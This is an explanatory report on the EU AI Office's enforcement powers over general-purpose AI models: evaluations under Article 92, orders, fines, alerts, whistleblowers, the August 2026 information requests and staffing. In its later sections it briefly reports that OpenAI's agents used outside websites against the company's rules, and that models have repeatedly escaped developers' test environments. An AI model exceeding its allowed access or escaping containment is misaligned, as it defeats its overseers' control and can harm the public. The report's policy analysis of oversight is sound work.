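Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself for either of two reasons. It can check whether the provider complies with the Act if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks at Union level, without having to request documents first. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office must consult the AI Board before either kind of evaluation, though the Act doesn't require the Board's consent.

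Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026 and, unlike the guidelines and the Code, is binding. The Commission can request access to a model's weights and source code, the servers that run it, and its internal state while it runs. It can ask for every level of access the provider's own employees have. The provider may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also set minimum speeds so that a slow connection doesn't disrupt a test with thousands of runs.

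The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record the tests. Otherwise, the provider could see the test questions and train its next model on them, or find out which dangers the AI Office was looking for.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It normally chooses them through an open call or from a standing list, but it can appoint members of its scientific panel directly. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert in writing.

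These conditions may be hard to meet, because the organisations with the most experience of frontier models often work for the companies that build them. For example, OpenAI hired Irregular to test GPT-6 Astra. The regulation requires the European Commission only to take such contracts into account, so the Commission could still appoint an evaluator that had a recent one. Refusing everyone with commercial ties would leave it very few candidates, but accepting them too readily would make it dependent on firms that hope for more work from the companies under investigation.

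### Orders to change or withdraw a model

Article 93 allows the Commission to "request" measures from a provider. Such a request is in practice an order, because the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds of measure that the Commission can request where "necessary and appropriate":

1. steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54
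2. measures to mitigate a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern"
3. restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it

The first kind of order doesn't mention Article 55. The Commission can therefore order a provider to complete its general documentation or appoint a representative, but it has no equally direct way to order the provider to redo a poor assessment of cyber risk. It would have to evaluate the model itself and find grounds for serious concern before it could order mitigation.

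Oddly, the text attaches no such condition to a withdrawal, the harshest measure. Read literally, the Commission could take a model off the market without testing it, but would have to test it before ordering better filters. A court would probably require a withdrawal to be proportionate, and the Commission would struggle to show that one was necessary without first trying something milder. The Commission can also fine a company for breaching Article 55, which gives the company a reason to fix its assessment without being ordered to.

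The Commission can also settle a case without issuing an order. Christoph (2026) writes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that during a structured dialogue, a provider can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can then make them legally binding and declare that there are no grounds for further action. Competition authorities in the EU close many cases in a similar way. If a model helps people attack power grids, its provider might commit to giving the advanced cyber functions only to vetted customers.

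In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows the European Commission to take interim measures before formal proceedings begin. The Commission can keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The evidence so far must point to a breach of the Act (a prima facie finding of an infringement). If a provider appears to have followed every rule but its model is still dangerous, the Commission would have to rely on Article 93 instead.

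A provider might challenge this power in court, because neither of the two provisions of the Act that the regulation relies on expressly mentions interim bans. Those provisions let the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings about fines. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model and that the regulation only speeds this up.

### Fines

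Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches the relevant rules, withholds information or gives misleading answers, refuses access to a model, or ignores a measure under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

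Christoph also gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that withhold information or refuse access. This appears to be a mistake, because Article 101 sets the same maximum for all these offences, and Mondaq also gives 3% for unanswered requests. The lower figures come from Article 99, where they apply to giving national authorities or certification bodies misleading information about AI systems.

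A fine of 3% of annual revenue equals about 11 days of a company's revenue. A developer that gained customers by releasing a model a month before its competitors might earn more from them than it would pay in the maximum fine. An order to withdraw the model could cost far more. In an interview with Help Net Security about AI systems, Edwin Weijdema of the data-protection company Veeam says he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a single penalty.

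Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The provider can see the documents behind the findings, with other companies' trade secrets removed. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file except the authorities' internal papers, but may not show the confidential parts to their client. If the Commission imposes a fine, the provider can challenge it before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

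The Commission has five years from the day a breach ends to impose a fine. Each request for information or other investigative step restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, although court proceedings can extend this limit. If a breach ended on 1 March 2027, the Commission would normally have until 1 March 2032. A request sent on 1 January 2030 would move the deadline to 1 January 2035.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | Main protection for the provider |
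| --- | --- | --- |
| Request information (Article 91) | When it needs the information to assess compliance | The request must state its purpose, deadline and the possible fines |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | When information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Prior consultation of the AI Board; a right to object to experts |
| Order measures (Article 93) | When necessary and appropriate; for mitigation, after an evaluation that raises serious concern | A right to comment first, except in urgent cases |
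| Impose a fine (Article 101) | After an intentional or negligent breach, including a refusal to cooperate | At least 21 days to reply, access to the file, review by the Court |

### How the powers would work together

In the earlier invented example of attacks on power grids, a company estimated that attackers using its model would succeed in 5% of attempts. This put the risk just under the company's own limit, while a rate of 10% would have put it well above. Suppose an employee tells the AI Office that the testers gave the model far less computing time than customers can buy.

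The AI Office could first ask the company about this informally. If the answers were vague, the Commission could use Article 91 to demand the complete test records. If the records left doubts, the AI Office could consult the Board and repeat the tests under Article 92 with full access and more computing time. A result of 10% would probably raise serious concern, so the Commission could order the company to restrict access or improve its filters. If the company had given false information about the test conditions in its answer under Article 91, the Commission could also fine it.

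Even with a cooperative company, this could easily take several months. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations alone. By the end, the company might have replaced the model with a more capable one. An order about the old model would then do little unless the Commission quickly applied its findings to the new one.

### The scientific panel

Independent experts can alert the AI Office to problems. The European Commission says it has recruited 60 of them for a scientific panel, which advises on how to classify and evaluate models. Under *Article 90*, as reproduced by RGPD, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or qualifies as a systemic-risk model. The panel must give its reasons.

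An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). That is 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The requirement protects companies from alerts based on one expert's private theory, but it could also delay a warning about a risk that only a few members understand. For example, a specialist in industrial control systems might have to persuade dozens of colleagues from other fields.

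To get documents that a company won't volunteer, the panel has to submit a reasoned request to the Commission, which may then demand them under Article 91. The Act also allows the Commission to respond to an alert but doesn't oblige it to. No qualified alert had become public by early December 2026.

### Complaints and whistleblowers

The AI Office has three channels for reports from other people, but only two suit complaints about a systemic-risk assessment. Help Net Security describes how the channels differ.

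| Channel | Who can use it | Does it cover Article 55? | Anonymous? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complaint Tool | Any person or organisation | No, only AI systems that the AI Office supervises | No |
| Downstream channel | Companies that build a system on someone else's model | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower Tool | People who work with a provider, including contractors | Yes | Yes |

A software firm that sells a hospital tool can complain about the model behind it, but a hospital that only buys the tool can't complain as a downstream provider or use the Complaint Tool to report a breach of Article 55. The hospital can still write to the AI Office informally or go through the software firm or a national authority. Under Article 88, national authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers when they need help with their own tasks.

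A downstream company that files a complaint has to explain what the provider did wrong and should attach evidence where it can. If the complaint leads to formal proceedings, the European Commission must hear the company's views before closing them. But a small firm may hesitate to complain under its own name about a supplier it can't easily replace.

The Whistleblower Tool is probably more valuable for risk assessments, because an evaluator who knows that a test was too weak usually works for the provider or one of its contractors. The tool gives that person a secure inbox where the AI Office can ask follow-up questions without learning their identity. The AI Office launched the tool to support the enforcement that began in August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

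### Signatories and non-signatories

The Commission has the same powers whether or not a company has signed the Code, but for a signatory, the AI Office can compare the company's Model Report with its Framework, and both with the Code. For example, if Google promised certain safeguards at a risk tier and released a model above that tier without them, the AI Office could see the mismatch in Google's own documents.

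Meta has not signed the code of practice, so the AI Office has to find out what the company does before it can judge whether that is enough. This is partly why non-signatories can expect more requests for information. Christoph thinks that visibly treating non-signatories differently would give other companies a reason to sign.

A signatory that breaks a commitment in the Code does not automatically break the law. The Commission can't fine a company merely because its Model Report was a week late. It has to show that the company breached the Act itself or refused to cooperate, although a broken commitment could be strong evidence that the company's assessment was inadequate.

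### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office used its new powers within a month to request information from providers. Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August and Mondaq to 29 August. The earlier date is more reliable because Mätzler's firm represents providers and dealt with the requests directly. News of the requests seems to have become public on 29 August, a Saturday. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen posted about them on LinkedIn that weekend.

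One set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. It also covered how they complied with EU copyright law.

Sources disagree on how many companies received the requests. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the second set alone, but Boursorama gives more than 30 as the total. In October, Virkkunen put the number of companies at about 10 for the safety requests and about 20 for the copyright requests, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her figures fit a total of roughly 30, so Mondaq has probably applied the total to one set.

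The Commission at first refused to name any recipients of the requests. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. None of the best-known Chinese developers has signed the Code, so the requests may be the AI Office's first formal contact with them about these rules. It is unclear whether the Chinese companies were asked about safety or copyright.

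With the requests, the Commission sent the companies guidance on how an external evaluation should work. This guidance may be the most important part of the exercise. The Code requires independent evaluators but lets companies find and choose them, and until now each company has had to decide for itself what makes a good external test.

The Commission's tone sharpened during the autumn. In September, after reports that OpenAI's agents had used outside websites against the company's rules, a Commission spokesperson said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In October, Virkkunen said there was a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure would release products they had not tested enough. cash's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* also quotes her as saying that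 the industry's warnings about the dangers of AI might be partly marketing, but that a company should not put a system it considers very dangerous on the market.

The requests are legally a preliminary step that may lead to formal proceedings, although some news reports called them an investigation. By 5 December 2026, the Commission had announced no proceedings over a general-purpose model, no evaluation under Article 92, and no orders or fines. The AI Office does not have to announce an evaluation, so it may have begun work that it hasn't disclosed.

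### People, contractors and access

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported, just before enforcement began, that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people. Two days later, a Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. The figures of 36 and 38 probably describe the same unit at slightly different times.

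The safety team has enough people to read the reports. If ten companies each released four systemic-risk models a year, the team would receive about 40 Model Reports, or roughly one per person. Testing the models would take far more work. Suppose a thorough test of one risk takes five people two months (an invented figure). Testing one model for all four specified risks would then take 40 person-months, so the whole team could test about 11 models a year if it did nothing else.

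The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, subject to the EU budget for 2027. A Pour Demain report, which Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The EU's Omnibus added a sentence to the Act saying that the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but this is without prejudice to the budget procedure, so it guarantees no money.

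The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for many AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Lawmakers made an exception for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure. If OpenAI sold a grid-control tool based on its own model, a national authority would check the tool and the AI Office would check the model. Each would need the other's findings to understand how the tool might fail.

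Contractors can fill some of the gaps. The AI Office has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, and one part of the contract is for evaluating AI agents, according to the AI Act Service Desk. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. It is building its own secure test environments so that it can examine the most advanced models without relying on what the companies report. The security of these environments will matter a great deal, because models have repeatedly escaped from their developers' test environments over the past year.

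The AI Office's staff and computers are of limited use if it can't access models at the right time. The Code entitles it to a report by the day of release, but not to earlier access to the model. It is unclear whether Article 92 covers unreleased models. A company could refuse access by citing the Act's exclusion for research models, and the Commission could respond by citing its broad view of a model's lifecycle.

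Early access would be most valuable for models that are good at cyber-attacks, because even a closed model could do a lot of damage in its first weeks, and a recall can't retrieve copies of an open model once its weights are released. A company may give early access voluntarily. etailment reports that the Commission is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about its test environments, but that it would not discuss particular model versions.

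### Dialogue or early penalties?

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the Commission's first tool of choice. It says the Commission will intensify them and can use its formal powers where dialogue isn't sufficient. The AI Office had held such talks with providers for a year before it could fine anyone.

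This approach makes sense partly because the methods for assessing systemic risks are new. A provider may fall short because nobody yet knows how to run a particular test well. Engineers also tend to speak more openly about a weak evaluation if they don't expect their answers to be used to justify a fine. For a small regulator, a conversation that leads to a better test within two weeks may do more for public safety than a penalty after two years of litigation.

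Before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society organisations urged the Commission in a letter to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the system's credibility depends on penalties in appropriate cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and suggested it might start with cyber risks. She also warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because there had been no visible "warning shot".

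The strongest reason to doubt a purely cooperative approach is that the rules leave so much open. Companies choose their own risk limits, and private talks leave no public record of what the AI Office accepts. Every provider could learn from a formal decision what the Commission considers inadequate, and a provider that disagreed could ask the Court to interpret Article 55. Dialogue also works only with companies that take part. The companies that received the copyright requests had stayed away from the informal talks, so in that area the AI Office has already moved on to its formal powers, as it had promised.

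The Digital Services Act offers a partial comparison. Its obligations for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months and later against TikTok, Meta and others, but imposed no fines in the first year. Christoph thinks the proceedings still led platforms to take the law more seriously. The team that ran them had more staff than the AI Office, had years of experience from competition cases, and dealt with platforms that change more slowly than AI models do.

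American politics makes firm enforcement harder. Most of the leading providers are American, and after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The fine shows that the Commission is prepared to penalise an American company despite such pressure. But the Digital Markets Act sets fairly specific competition rules, while a fine under Article 55 would rest on a judgement about whether a company had assessed a risk well enough. That judgement is easier to attack as political, so the Commission has a reason to start with a very clear case, such as a provider that refuses to answer a request.

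Touzet's six months end in early February 2027. The Commission is unlikely to impose a fine by then, because it needs time to gather evidence, issue preliminary findings and let the provider reply. It could realistically open proceedings, begin an evaluation or make a provider's commitments binding. Christoph thinks commitments could be powerful if the Commission uses them early and transparently, but warns that if it accepts vague assurances, providers would learn that the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation. For the cyber risks that worried the Commission most in 2026, a useful commitment would be specific enough to test. For example, a provider could commit to having independent experts check the isolation of a test environment before it lets a new model attack anything inside.
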